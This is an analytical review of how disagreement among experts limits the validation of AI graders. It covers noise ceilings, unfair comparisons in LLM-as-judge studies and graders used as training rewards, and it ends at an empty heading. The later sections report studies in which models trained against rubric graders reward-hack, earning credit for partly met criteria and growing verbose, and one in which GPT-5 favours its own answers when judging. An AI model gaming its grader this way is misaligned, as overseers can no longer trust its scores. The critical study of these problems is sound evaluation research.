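When experts give numerical scores, researchers often measure agreement by correlation. The limit then has a simple formula, which goes back to work the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

Spearman showed that random error in two measurements makes their correlation lower than it would otherwise be, an effect known as attenuation:

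observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A perfect grader has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so its correlation with an expert's scores is the square root of the reliability of those scores. If experts differ only by random error of the same size, that reliability equals the correlation between two experts. For example, if two experts' scores correlate at 0.49, the ceiling on a grader's correlation with either expert is 0.70. The ceiling is again at or above the correlation between the experts, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the number.

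The eighty raters who scored language learners' speech provide a good check on the formula. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, so a perfect grader should correlate with a single rater at the square root of that, 0.62. The consensus of the raters is a close stand-in for a perfect grader, and its correlation with a single rater was about 0.6. If the consensus is the reference label, its reliability by the averaging formula is 0.98 and the ceiling is 0.99.

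If all eighty raters marked down a regional accent, that bias would count as reliable variation, and a grader would need to share it to reach 0.99.

Neuroscientists call this kind of limit a noise ceiling. Their models predict how the brain responds to a picture or a sound. But responses to the same stimulus vary from one presentation to the next, and no model can predict the random part of that variation. Neuroscientists therefore estimate how well a perfect model would do and judge real models against that estimate.

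When the data come from several people, one common method gives an upper and a lower estimate, and the ceiling should lie between them. Researchers correlate each person's responses with the average of the whole group, which gives the upper estimate because the average includes that person's own noise. They also correlate each person's responses with the average of everyone else's. This gives the lower estimate because the average of a limited number of people is noisy.

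Med Evidence Bench compares each physician with a panel of colleagues to get its human baseline, which resembles the lower estimate. If such a panel were used as a grader, it would score about 0.904 against a single physician, so the upper limit must be at least that high.

### A supposed ceiling in brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and specialists classify each recording as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found that specialists agreed 82–88% of the time. Programs that do the same task had stopped improving at just under 90% accuracy on TUAB, a standard collection of recordings from Temple University Hospital, and one team of researchers suggested that this was the upper limit.

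In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues then raised one model's accuracy from 85.3% to 99.0% by training a second program to combine its results for short windows of each recording. Earlier programs also classified windows separately, but they typically averaged the results, which could dilute a brief abnormality that a specialist would consider decisive.

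They explain that the specialists' 82–88% agreement was never an upper limit for TUAB. A panel had labelled the recordings by consensus, so the program only had to learn one team's standard. The hospital's curators had also selected the recordings for their relevance to the task. Agreement between independent specialists elsewhere is weak evidence of how predictable one panel's labels are on a selected set.

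A jump from 89.8% to 99.0% calls for some caution. One caption gives the number of recordings behind the accuracy figures as 2,993, which would include those used for training. This may just be an error, since Zhu and colleagues also report two or three mistakes per run on the 276 test recordings, an accuracy of about 99%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their method on a larger collection of 26,504 recordings, with labels that software had extracted from clinicians' written reports. Accuracy was about 87%, which they interpret as close to the ceiling set by disagreement between specialists. The derivation suggests there may be more room for improvement. The ceiling for predicting one specialist's verdict could be as high as 90% if specialists agree 82% of the time, and almost 94% if they agree 88% of the time.

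Comparing the two collections doesn't isolate the effect of labelling on the upper limit, because the larger one is more varied, its labels may contain extraction errors, and Zhu and colleagues used only one of their four first-stage models on it. But the 99.0% result shows that a rate of agreement from one set of experts and recordings can't serve as a limit for another.

### What remains of the ceiling claim

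The experts' agreement with each other is a lower bound on the highest agreement a grader could reach with them, not an upper limit. The two are equal in raw agreement only if the experts are unanimous or evenly divided on every item. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* rightly calls the usual practice of treating expert agreement as an upper limit a heuristic that researchers adopt without proof. A grader that falls short of the experts' figure has room to improve, and one that matches it probably does too.

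The claim that a higher score doesn't show better judgment is more defensible. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that a classifier that outperforms a reasonable model of a human may only be learning noise in the dataset. A grader can't predict random errors in verdicts it has never seen, but it can learn the habits and shared mistakes of a particular group of experts. A higher score would show better judgment if a correct answer existed and errors were independent, but agreement figures can't establish either condition.

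The 1992 version, which is about measurement, holds up best. When experts disagree, their verdicts provide only limited evidence about a grader, and two verdicts per item may not even show how far the grader is from the ceiling. Researchers who report a ceiling should give it as a range, such as 77.5% to 87.1% for HealthBench, and name the reference label it applies to.

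## Graders that agree with experts more than experts agree with each other

In several studies, a model grader agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen because a grader that gives the most common verdict will agree with the experts more often than a second expert who is sometimes in the minority. But some of the reported leads come from scoring the grader against the pooled verdict of several experts and each expert against a single colleague. When researchers score both the same way, the lead usually shrinks and sometimes disappears.

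### Four reported leads

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The researchers had people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie, so its score excluded the comparisons on which it was least stable. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

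Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*. A "jury" of three language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. BERTScore, an older program that measures how closely the words of a response resemble those of a reference answer, scored 0.44, slightly higher than the correlation between clinicians, even though it cannot assess whether medical advice is sound.

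Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 language models on a narrower task. The models and three human annotators each compared 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other. Five models had a higher average kappa with the annotators, between 0.804 and 0.813.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) has the largest gap between a grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other. Sixteen practising managers each gave 40 ratings, scoring an AI model's business decisions in ten scenarios from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The rank correlation between two managers' ratings averaged 0.158. The model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean ratings.

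| Study | Experts or raters with each other | Grader | What the grader had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (agreement, no ties) | 81% | 85% | One person |
| MedHELM (intraclass correlation) | 0.43 | 0.47 | Clinicians' ratings |
| Han and colleagues (kappa) | 0.801 | 0.804 to 0.813 (top five) | Each annotator in turn, then averaged |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues (rank correlation) | 0.158 | 0.715 | The mean of 16 managers |

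### Matching an average is easier

Ozturk Birim and colleagues' comparison is the most unequal of the four. A single manager's ratings contain a lot of random variation, most of which cancels out in the mean of 16 managers. The grader therefore had a much steadier target to match than the managers did when they were compared with each other.

The advantage exists for yes-or-no verdicts too. Suppose three experts and a grader are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two experts agree on 82% of items. The majority verdict of the three experts is right 97% of the time, and the grader agrees with it on 88% of items. The grader therefore seems six points better than the experts, even though it is equally accurate.

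For numerical scores, the advantage has a simple formula. If the grader's average correlation with a single rater is *r*, the raters' average correlation with each other is *h*, and their scores are about equally spread out, then:

correlation with the mean of k raters = r × √k / √[1 + (k − 1) × h]

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people rated each of 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, and five language models graded the same answers. On "task quality", which covers whether an answer meets the checkable requirements of the question, the models' average correlation with the mean of the three ratings was 0.519. The raters' average correlation with each other was 0.474, so the models seemed to agree with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. But when the models were compared with one rater at a time, their correlation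 was 0.418, lower than the correlation between raters.

The formula turns 0.418 into 0.519, so averaging the raters accounts for the whole apparent lead.

Mukherjee and colleagues then made the comparison fair in another way. They set aside one rater, averaged the other two, and scored both the models and the rater they had set aside against that average. They repeated this for each rater. Their results are angles, which convert to approximate correlations:

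| What the raters judged | One model (average) | Five models averaged | The rater set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

In the unequal comparison, the average of the five models was ahead of a human on all three rubrics. In the fair comparison, it was ahead only on task quality, and it still had the advantage of combining five graders' scores against one person's. The best single model also had a small lead on task quality, at about 0.57.

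The formula also allows a fair comparison between Claude and the managers. Claude's correlation of 0.715 with the mean of 16 managers implies an average correlation of about 0.33 with a single manager, while two managers correlate at 0.16 on average. Similarly, one manager should correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15, compared with Claude's 0.715. The conversion is rough, because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the study used ranks, but Claude's correlation is about twice a manager's in both comparisons.

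The value of that lead is less clear. The managers rated almost everything highly, averaging 4.58 out of 5, which leaves little variation for two managers to agree about. Claude averaged 3.53, and its score was within one point of the managers' mean on only 57.5% of the ratings. A grader that always gave a 4 would have been within one point on at least 79%, because no more than 21% of the means could be below 3 if the overall average was 4.58. Claude ranked the decisions somewhat as the managers did on average, but its scores were a poor guide to theirs. The sample also has only ten scenarios.

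Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that Claude matches the aggregate opinion more consistently than any one expert matches another. That conclusion is too strong even for their own comparison, because the two managers who agreed most had a correlation of 0.88.

MedHELM's comparison may favor the grader, because the average of three models' scores contains less random variation than one clinician's ratings. If two clinicians correlate at 0.43, the average of three clinicians should correlate at about 0.55 with a fourth. The three-model jury's correlation of 0.47 is lower than that.

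### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) formalized the fair comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their procedure checks whether a model could replace one annotator in a group, and it requires at least three annotators.

With three physicians, the test would first set aside physician A and count, for each item, how many of the other two agree with A and how many agree with the grader. Whichever has the higher count gets credit for the item, and both get credit if they tie. The test would then do the same with physician B set aside, and then with physician C. The grader passes if it does well enough, by a statistical test, against at least half of the physicians.

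"Well enough" includes an allowance for models being cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 (20 percentage points) when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Suppose the grader and physician A tie on 70% of items, A does better on 20% and the grader does better on 10%. Ties count for both, so A gets credit on 90% of items and the grader on 80%. That 10-point gap is within the 20-point allowance, so the grader would pass on a large enough sample.

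A pass is therefore evidence that a grader is an acceptable substitute for an expert, but not that it outperforms one. To test whether it does, researchers would have to set the allowance to zero.

Judge's Verdict has the three annotators that the test needs. HealthBench mostly has two physicians per case, so a researcher could apply the test only to the small share of cases with three or more, and only for physicians who graded enough of those cases.

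The test makes the comparison fair, but it still measures agreement with the other annotators, so a grader can score higher by sharing their mistakes.

### What remains after a fair comparison

The lead in Judge's Verdict can't come from an easier target, because Han and colleagues compared each model with the annotators one at a time. But the lead is very small: the best model is 0.012 above the annotators, and the paper gives no confidence interval. With 1,994 items, the margin of error on a kappa near 0.8 is roughly 0.02 either way, although comparing raters on the same items would reduce the margin on the difference. The leaders are also the best of 54 models, and selecting the highest scores from a large group tends to include some that are high by luck.

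Han and colleagues call four of the five leading models "super-consistent", which they say could mean that the models are more reliable than people or that they oversimplify complex judgments. The label depends on a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a model's kappa and the human average. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators. The human average also changes with the model under test, so Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z-score even though its kappa of 0.798 is below the human baseline of 0.801, and GPT-4.5 counts as "human-like" even though its kappa is higher than that of one "super-consistent" model. With a threshold of 1.5 instead of 1, no model would have qualified as "super-consistent".

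A bigger problem is that the study's kappa does not measure consistency. To find out whether a grader is more consistent than an expert, researchers would need to give both the same items twice.

For the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues had their main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, grade the same responses again against unchanged criteria. It reversed 7.3% of its verdicts, which is fairly steady, but they have no equivalent figure for their physicians to compare it with.

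Steadiness raises a grader's agreement with experts only if the grader's usual verdict is also the experts' usual verdict, so this explanation depends on the grader being able to predict the majority.

A model could easily gain a lead as small as the one in Judge's Verdict by predicting the majority verdict. Suppose the annotators differ only by random slips, and treat their scores as yes-or-no verdicts, with both equally common. A kappa of 0.801 between annotators would then mean that each is right about 94.7% of the time. A perfect predictor of the typical verdict would have a kappa of about 0.89 with each annotator. The best model's kappa of 0.813 would mean it is right about 95.4% of the time, so even on these generous assumptions it would be less than one percentage point more accurate than an annotator.

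The models with the highest agreement in that study weren't the most capable. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with the annotators' average (0.880). GPT-5's chat version came 33rd of 54 (0.809), behind Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo. The older models may be better at this task, or GPT-5 may have applied a standard that differed from the annotators' and was sometimes better. Kappa and correlation would be the same in either case.

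A grader may also agree with experts more than they agree with each other because it has learned their biases. In ClinConsensus, for example, training a small grader on physicians' verdicts raised its agreement with them, but the grader may have learned sound clinical standards, the physicians' biases, or both.

Models can also share biases with each other, which makes it harder for them to agree with experts more than experts do. On linguistic acceptability, the models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested correlated with each other at 0.356, about as well as the human raters did (0.357), but they correlated with the humans at only 0.207. The models seem to have shared a standard different from the humans', so adding more models made their average rating steadier without bringing it much closer to people's judgments. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar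 models would fall short of a single human on the two more subjective rubrics.

The nine grader set-ups in the Japanese study also shared a bias, scoring responses more strictly than the physicians' final labels did. The agreement figures barely show the size of this bias. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash in its default setting had nearly identical macro F1 scores (0.851 and 0.847), but Qwen's scores for whole responses were 0.046 too low on average, and Gemini's were 0.130 too low.

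### The Japanese study in full

The Japanese study reports both the grader's lead and the figures needed to judge it. Two physicians independently decided whether one existing response to each consultation met each criterion. A physician-led group of the study's authors then settled the labels for items on which the two disagreed or whose wording had changed, which produced adjudicated labels for 997 items from 77 consultations. Hisada and colleagues scored the graders against these labels, but used the two physicians' agreement with each other as the benchmark for human performance.

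| Who was compared | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The two physicians with each other | 0.756 |
| Nine grader set-ups with the adjudicated labels | 0.795 to 0.851 |
| Physician A with the adjudicated labels | 0.858 |
| Physician B with the adjudicated labels | 0.898 |
| Graders with individual physicians, on overlapping English cases | 0.667 to 0.674 |
| Those English-language physicians with each other | 0.728 |

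All nine set-ups scored above 0.756. Hisada and colleagues recognise that this is partly because adjudication removed individual differences in interpretation from the labels. Both physicians scored higher than the best grader against the same labels, by 0.007 and 0.047.

That comparison has the opposite flaw, because the physicians' own verdicts went into the labels. They agreed on 75.6% of items, and on those items the label would normally be their shared verdict, so each of them matched it automatically. On the other 24.4%, one had said "met" and the other "not met", so whatever the reviewers decided, exactly one of them was right. The physicians' average agreement with the labels therefore had to be about 75.6% + 12.2%, or 87.8%. The average of 0.858 and 0.898 is 0.878. (Macro F1 and raw agreement are nearly equal here because close to half of the labels were "met".)

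The physicians would have had the same average if the reviewers had tossed a coin for every disputed item. The grader's 0.851 had no such built-in advantage. The physicians' individual scores suggest that the reviewers chose physician B's verdict in about 58% of disputes and physician A's in about 42%, but the scores don't measure how accurate either physician was.

A fair comparison would be the grader's agreement with one physician at a time. Hisada and colleagues don't report it, but their figures narrow it down. On a disputed item, the grader always matches exactly one of the two physicians. Its average agreement with a single physician therefore depends on how it did on the undisputed items:

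| Grader's match with the labels on disputed items | On undisputed items | Grader's agreement with one physician | Lead over a second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 85% | 9.5 points |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 4.6 points |
| 85% | 85% | 77% | 1 point |

These estimates assume that the reviewers didn't change verdicts the physicians agreed on. The lead disappears only if the grader matched the labels on more than 89% of disputed items, which would mean it did better on items the physicians disagreed on than on items they agreed on. That is unlikely, so Qwen3.8-27B probably agrees with a Japanese physician more than a second physician does, but the lead could be far smaller than the gap between 0.851 and 0.756 suggests. Hisada and colleagues released the physicians' labels, so other researchers should be able to check this.

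On English cases, by contrast, graders agreed with physicians less than physicians agreed with each other. Hisada and colleagues found 52 consultations that also appear in HealthBench's public file of physician verdicts, with 412 cases and 852 verdicts. On these cases, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, compared with 0.728 between the physicians.

The reference label may not explain the reversal, because several other things changed as well. Different physicians judged different responses, the language was English, and the public file covers only HealthBench's general consensus criteria. With 412 cases, the margin of error is around five points either way, about as large as the gap. On a larger sample of the same file, GPT-4.1 came out slightly ahead of the physicians. The English result is still a good reason not to assume that a score of 0.851 against adjudicated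 labels would carry over to individual physicians.

### How adjudicators can be swayed

Adjudicated labels are usually better than a single expert's verdict, because someone has taken a second look at the difficult items. But the labels are independent of the first verdicts only if the adjudicator is also independent of them.

In the Japanese study, the reviewers received only the items on which the physicians disagreed or whose wording had changed. If both physicians made the same mistake on an item, nobody reviewed it, and a grader that got it right was marked wrong. One of the eight physicians who gave the first verdicts also took part in the review, so one reviewer had already taken a side in some of the disputes, though this may have made little difference. The physicians also revised the criteria in the same session in which they applied them, so they may have read the criteria differently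 from someone who saw only the finished version.

An adjudicator who sees a model's verdict could distort the result much more. In the Japanese study, reviewers decided 24.4% of the labels. If they had sided with the grader on all the disputed items instead of half, its score would have risen by 12 points with no change in its verdicts. Nothing suggests that Hisada and colleagues showed the reviewers the grader's verdicts, but the risk of distortion is a good reason to keep them hidden.

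When a rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. They may be right, but the fluency of GPT-4's explanations may also have persuaded raters. A control group that saw equally fluent explanations for the opposite choice would have shown how much of the effect came from the writing.

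Some benchmarks now use models to decide most of the correct answers. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three AI systems, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to decide the correct verdicts for 750 questions about hospital records. All three systems agreed on 556 questions, and two of the three agreed on another 183. Clinicians directly decided only the remaining 11, on which all three systems gave different answers.

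This saves clinicians a lot of time, and the systems worked from detailed decision rules that clinicians had written and checked. As a safeguard, Chatrath and colleagues also had a board of clinicians review a sample of cases without seeing the systems' verdicts. Outside that sample, though, a mistake that two of the three systems shared would count as the correct answer. A model that made the same mistake would then score better than one that didn't, and better than a clinician who noticed it.

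### Evidence that would make a lead meaningful

A grader's lead over experts would mean more if it were measured against something other than the experts' first verdicts. For some medical judgments, researchers could use what happened to the patient. If a physician and a grader disagree about whether a patient's symptoms called for emergency care, a later diagnosis of a heart attack is strong evidence that they did. A single case isn't conclusive, because sensible advice can precede a bad outcome by chance, but a few hundred cases would be informative. HealthBench can't provide this evidence because its conversations don't involve real patients.

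Verified facts are another option. One of CliniCARE-Bench's questions is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. In a clear case, the answer depends on whether creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter from the blood, rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times its earlier level. Anyone with the record can check this, and a grader that got it right more often than physicians did would have a real advantage. The question has no clear answer for a patient on long-term dialysis, whose creatinine doesn't reflect how well the kidneys work. Facts can settle only some of the questions experts are asked to judge, and usually not the ones they disagree about most.

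For the rest, independent adjudication is probably the best available test. Researchers could give new specialists the items on which the grader contradicts an expert. The specialists should give their own verdicts before seeing the other two, which should be unlabelled and in random order. They should also receive some items on which the grader and the experts all agreed, since that is the only way to find shared mistakes.

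The main result is how often the specialists side with the grader. If they do so on 60 of 100 disputed items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. If they do so on 240 of 400, it runs from about 55% to 65%. Reviewing 400 items would take a few specialists several days, a small effort to check a grader that may go on to give tens of thousands of verdicts.

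## How expert disagreement affects comparisons between models

Experts can disagree about a quarter of individual verdicts and still rank two models correctly, because each model's score averages hundreds or thousands of verdicts. Averaging cancels out random errors but not errors that the graders share. Even after averaging, noisy verdicts can make the gap between two models look smaller than it is.

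### What averaging removes

On both HealthBench and GDPval, the reliability of one expert's verdicts is about 0.37, so roughly 63% of the variation depends on who graded. Averaging the verdicts of *k* experts on the same item shrinks that part to 63%/*k*. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, the average has a reliability of *k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*], by the Spearman-Brown formula given earlier for intraclass correlations. With *r* = 0.37, the reliability is about 0.64 for three experts and 0.84 for nine. GDPval's nine verdicts per task are spread over three outputs, so 0.64 applies to a single output.

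A model's overall score is even steadier because it also averages over tasks. If a model wins half of its 1,980 comparisons, random differences between experts add a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points to its win rate. The choice of tasks adds between 2.3 and 4 points, depending on how similar the model's three outputs for the same task are. Hiring more graders would reduce only the 1.7 points, so an evaluator with extra money should usually spend it on more tasks. This calculation assumes independent errors, and the margin is wider if a few unusually strict graders do much of the grading.

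### What averaging keeps

If every grader prefers long answers, the average will too, and more verdicts will only make the biased score more precise.

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *CLR-voyance*. They trained a small model to support decisions about hospital patients and asked physicians to compare its answers with GPT-5's without knowing which was which. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the small model in 85.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5 judged the two models' answers, it chose its own every time, and collecting more comparisons would not have corrected this.

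Whether a preference shared by graders is an error depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work, especially the layout, and its win rate with human graders on GDPval rose by five points. Before the change, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A client would be right to prefer a clean document, but someone using the win rate to measure sound analysis would mistake better formatting for better reasoning. Adding graders would not separate the effect of formatting from that of reasoning.

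### Whole models and single responses

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) measured agreement at both levels using 2,500 responses collected from 25 models. A group of 151 non-experts recruited online rated 300 of the responses on five qualities, such as how original or guarded a response was. Three language models rated all 2,500.

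For single responses, the correlation between ratings by humans and by model graders ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the quality being rated. When ratings were averaged for each evaluated model, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. In both cases, it was lowest for deference to the user and highest for guardedness. Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of the model graders' scores, which probably raised all these correlations.

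Averaging helped less than the Spearman-Brown formula might suggest. Each model's human score rested on a median of 37 ratings. If all 37 had been ratings of one response, their average would have had a reliability of at least 0.7. Contreras randomly split each model's ratings into halves, compared the halves, and used the formula to estimate the reliability of the full set. The estimates were only 0.31 to 0.62.

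Thirty-seven ratings can separate a guarded response from an open one, but models differ from each other less than single responses do. Each model's ratings also covered only 7 to 19 responses, so a model could score higher because its sample included different prompts. Ranking models therefore requires knowing how reliable their average scores are, which can't be calculated from agreement on single items alone.

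An automated grader's average scores for models can correlate very highly with human averages and still be far off for one model. In *FindLink* (2026), a study of systems that assess scientific connections, human and automated scores for 12 systems correlated at 0.958, but reviewers gave Hunyuan-7B 3.48 out of 5 and the automated grader gave it 2.25. A correlation this high is also easier to reach when the systems range from poor to excellent, so it is weak evidence that the grader can rank the best three correctly.

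Contreras also found that model graders' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with average word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. He interprets this as a bias in the model graders. But the human averages for verbosity had a reliability of just 0.31, so random error would limit their correlation with word count to about 0.56. Correcting for that error raises the human correlation from 0.44 to about 0.79. People may rely on length nearly as much as the models do but rate less consistently.

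### The pull towards parity

Random errors do not cancel out of a win rate. Suppose one of two deliverables really is better, and an expert identifies it with probability *p*. If the model's work is better in a share *w* of comparisons, the model wins when its work is better and the expert is right, or when its work is worse and the expert is wrong:

observed win rate = pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)

This can also be written as:

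observed win rate = 50% + (2p − 1)(w − 50%)

The distance from 50% therefore shrinks by a factor of 2*p* − 1. If GDPval's experts were equally accurate on every comparison, made independent errors and never called a tie, their 70.8% agreement would imply that *p* is about 0.82. The factor is then 0.64:

| True win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 35% | 40% |
| 48% | 49% |
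| 65% | 60% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 95% | 79% |

More verdicts of the same kind would make the estimate of 31% more precise but no closer to the model's true win rate of 20%. Taking a majority vote on each output would reduce the error. If three independent experts are each right 82% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time, and the model would appear to win 25% of comparisons.

The derivation assumes that errors are symmetric, meaning that experts are as likely to miss a better deliverable from the model as one from the professional. If so, noise can't move a model from one side of 50% to the other. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 46%, so disagreement between experts hardly affects the claim that it was close to parity. GPT-5's 39% would correspond to about 33%, so the observed rate makes it look closer to professionals than it was. For a model that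 has overtaken professionals, noise lowers the observed rate, and an observed 74% would mean a true rate of about 87%.

These corrections are rough because experts are not equally accurate on every comparison. If *p* were always 0.82, no model could appear to win less than 18% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5%, and counting ties as half a win would raise that to 18% only if more than a tenth of its comparisons were ties. Experts must have judged its work more accurately than average, so their errors raise the apparent win rates of very weak models by less than the table shows.

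Errors that favor one side are a bigger problem for claims of parity than errors that affect both sides equally. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time when the model's work is better, but only 75% of the time when the professional's is, perhaps because the model's mistakes are hard to spot in a polished report. A model whose work is better in 45% of comparisons would then appear to win 54%. Researchers could test for this by adding a calculation error to some well-presented deliverables and giving some accurate ones a clumsy layout, then checking which fault the experts miss more often.

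Counting "wins or ties" as success also favors the model being evaluated. If experts can't tell which deliverable is better in 20% of comparisons, the model's success rate gains about 10 percentage points when they guess and all 20 when they call a tie.

A model could have a 50% win rate against professionals for several reasons. Its work may be nearly equal to theirs on every task, or clearly better on half of the tasks and clearly worse on the other half. Graders who choose at random would also produce a win rate of about 50%, whatever the quality of the work. Agreement between experts helps to distinguish these cases, because it would be high if the differences were clear and no better than chance if graders chose at random. A claim that a model matches professionals is therefore much easier to interpret when it is reported with the experts' agreement rate for that model.

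### Why the problem grows at the frontier

Graders can easily tell a good report from a bad one. As models improve, more comparisons are between two good reports, and more responses fall in the range of quality where experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians disagreed most about responses of borderline quality.

Suppose experts are right about 95% of clear comparisons and 60% of close ones. If 80% of a weak model's comparisons are clear, the experts' average accuracy is 88%. If only 30% of a strong model's comparisons are clear, their average accuracy is about 71%. A true improvement of ten points, spread evenly over both kinds of comparison, would appear as 7.6 points for the weak model and about four for the strong one. Detecting the improvement would take more than three times as many comparisons for the strong model as for the weak one.

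Ratings on a scale similarly become less reliable when the items are more alike, even if the raters are as careful as before. If the real variance among the items halves, a single-rater reliability of 0.37 drops to 0.23, and it takes six raters instead of three to reach 0.64. The managers' uniformly high ratings in the study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues are an example of this problem.

Expert disagreement makes models harder to compare when they are close in quality. A model that is far better than professionals is easy to compare with them, but it is still hard to compare with its closest rivals. In November 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval were within ten rating points of each other, so the leader would be expected to win about 51% of comparisons with the third.

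### Graders as a training reward

AI developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied this method to medicine, with rubrics written for each prompt.

Training can turn a divided opinion into a fixed rule. Suppose 60% of physicians would accept "see a doctor soon" as a referral to urgent care and 40% would reject it. A grader that predicts the majority opinion will accept it every time, so the model will have no incentive to write "go to the emergency department now". A reward equal to the share of physicians who would accept the wording would keep some incentive to give the more specific advice.

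The grader's own errors are a further problem. In an ordinary evaluation, the model has not adapted to the grader. But training with the grader changes the model in whatever direction raises its score, so a grading error that was rare in the meta-evaluation can become common.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with two different graders and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members rejected the credit. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader, GPT-4o mini, and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B.

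The rise to 65% may partly reflect a lack of real progress. Once a model has learned the criteria it can satisfy, grading mistakes will make up a larger share of its new credits, even if it isn't getting better at exploiting the grader. But the model trained with the weaker grader also declined on a separate test, HealthBench scored by GPT-4.1, where it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger grader finished at 0.316.

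This difference was hard to predict from the graders' agreement with experts. On a separate set of medical answers, GPT-4o mini scored a macro F1 of 0.763 against expert labels and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802. Both are above the 0.681 that HealthBench's physicians score against each other. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but an evaluator who checked only whether a grader agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with each other could have approved both. Over the whole study, the panel unanimously rejected about seven times as many of GPT-4o mini's credits as of GPT-OSS-120B's.

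Many of the wrongly credited answers met only part of a criterion or left the required point implicit. Physicians may also disagree about implicit advice, as they seem to have done in ClinConsensus. When they do, training rewards the more lenient reading.

### When the rubric is the problem

Training with a better grader still left problems. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the original medical model with the version trained by the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

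Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something. The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the reversal, since they told the judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. No experts took part in that comparison, so it shows that two ways of using model graders conflict, but it doesn't prove that medical quality fell.

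Other training experiments show a similar incentive to cover more points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a reward that scores each criterion separately with one that gives the whole answer a single score. Before any adjustment for length, separate scoring led to a result of 56.19 on the difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 50.50 for the single score. One explanation in the report is that a single score stops rising once an answer seems good enough, while separate scoring keeps rewarding each additional point, so answers grow longer.

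Rubrics can also stop distinguishing between answers as a model's scores improve. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model received full credit for all eight of its answers on 41.2% of prompts after 600 training steps, so any remaining differences in quality between those answers did not affect the score.

Evaluating a trained model with a different grader from the one used in training is a useful precaution. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) used a small grader in training and GPT-4.1 for its HealthBench results, then rescored the same answers with other graders. The paper acknowledges that this reduces the concern about bias but doesn't rule bias out, since graders can share a preference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training grader and a stronger one every 20 steps, but the stronger grader is also a language model.

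### Experts' judgments of trained models

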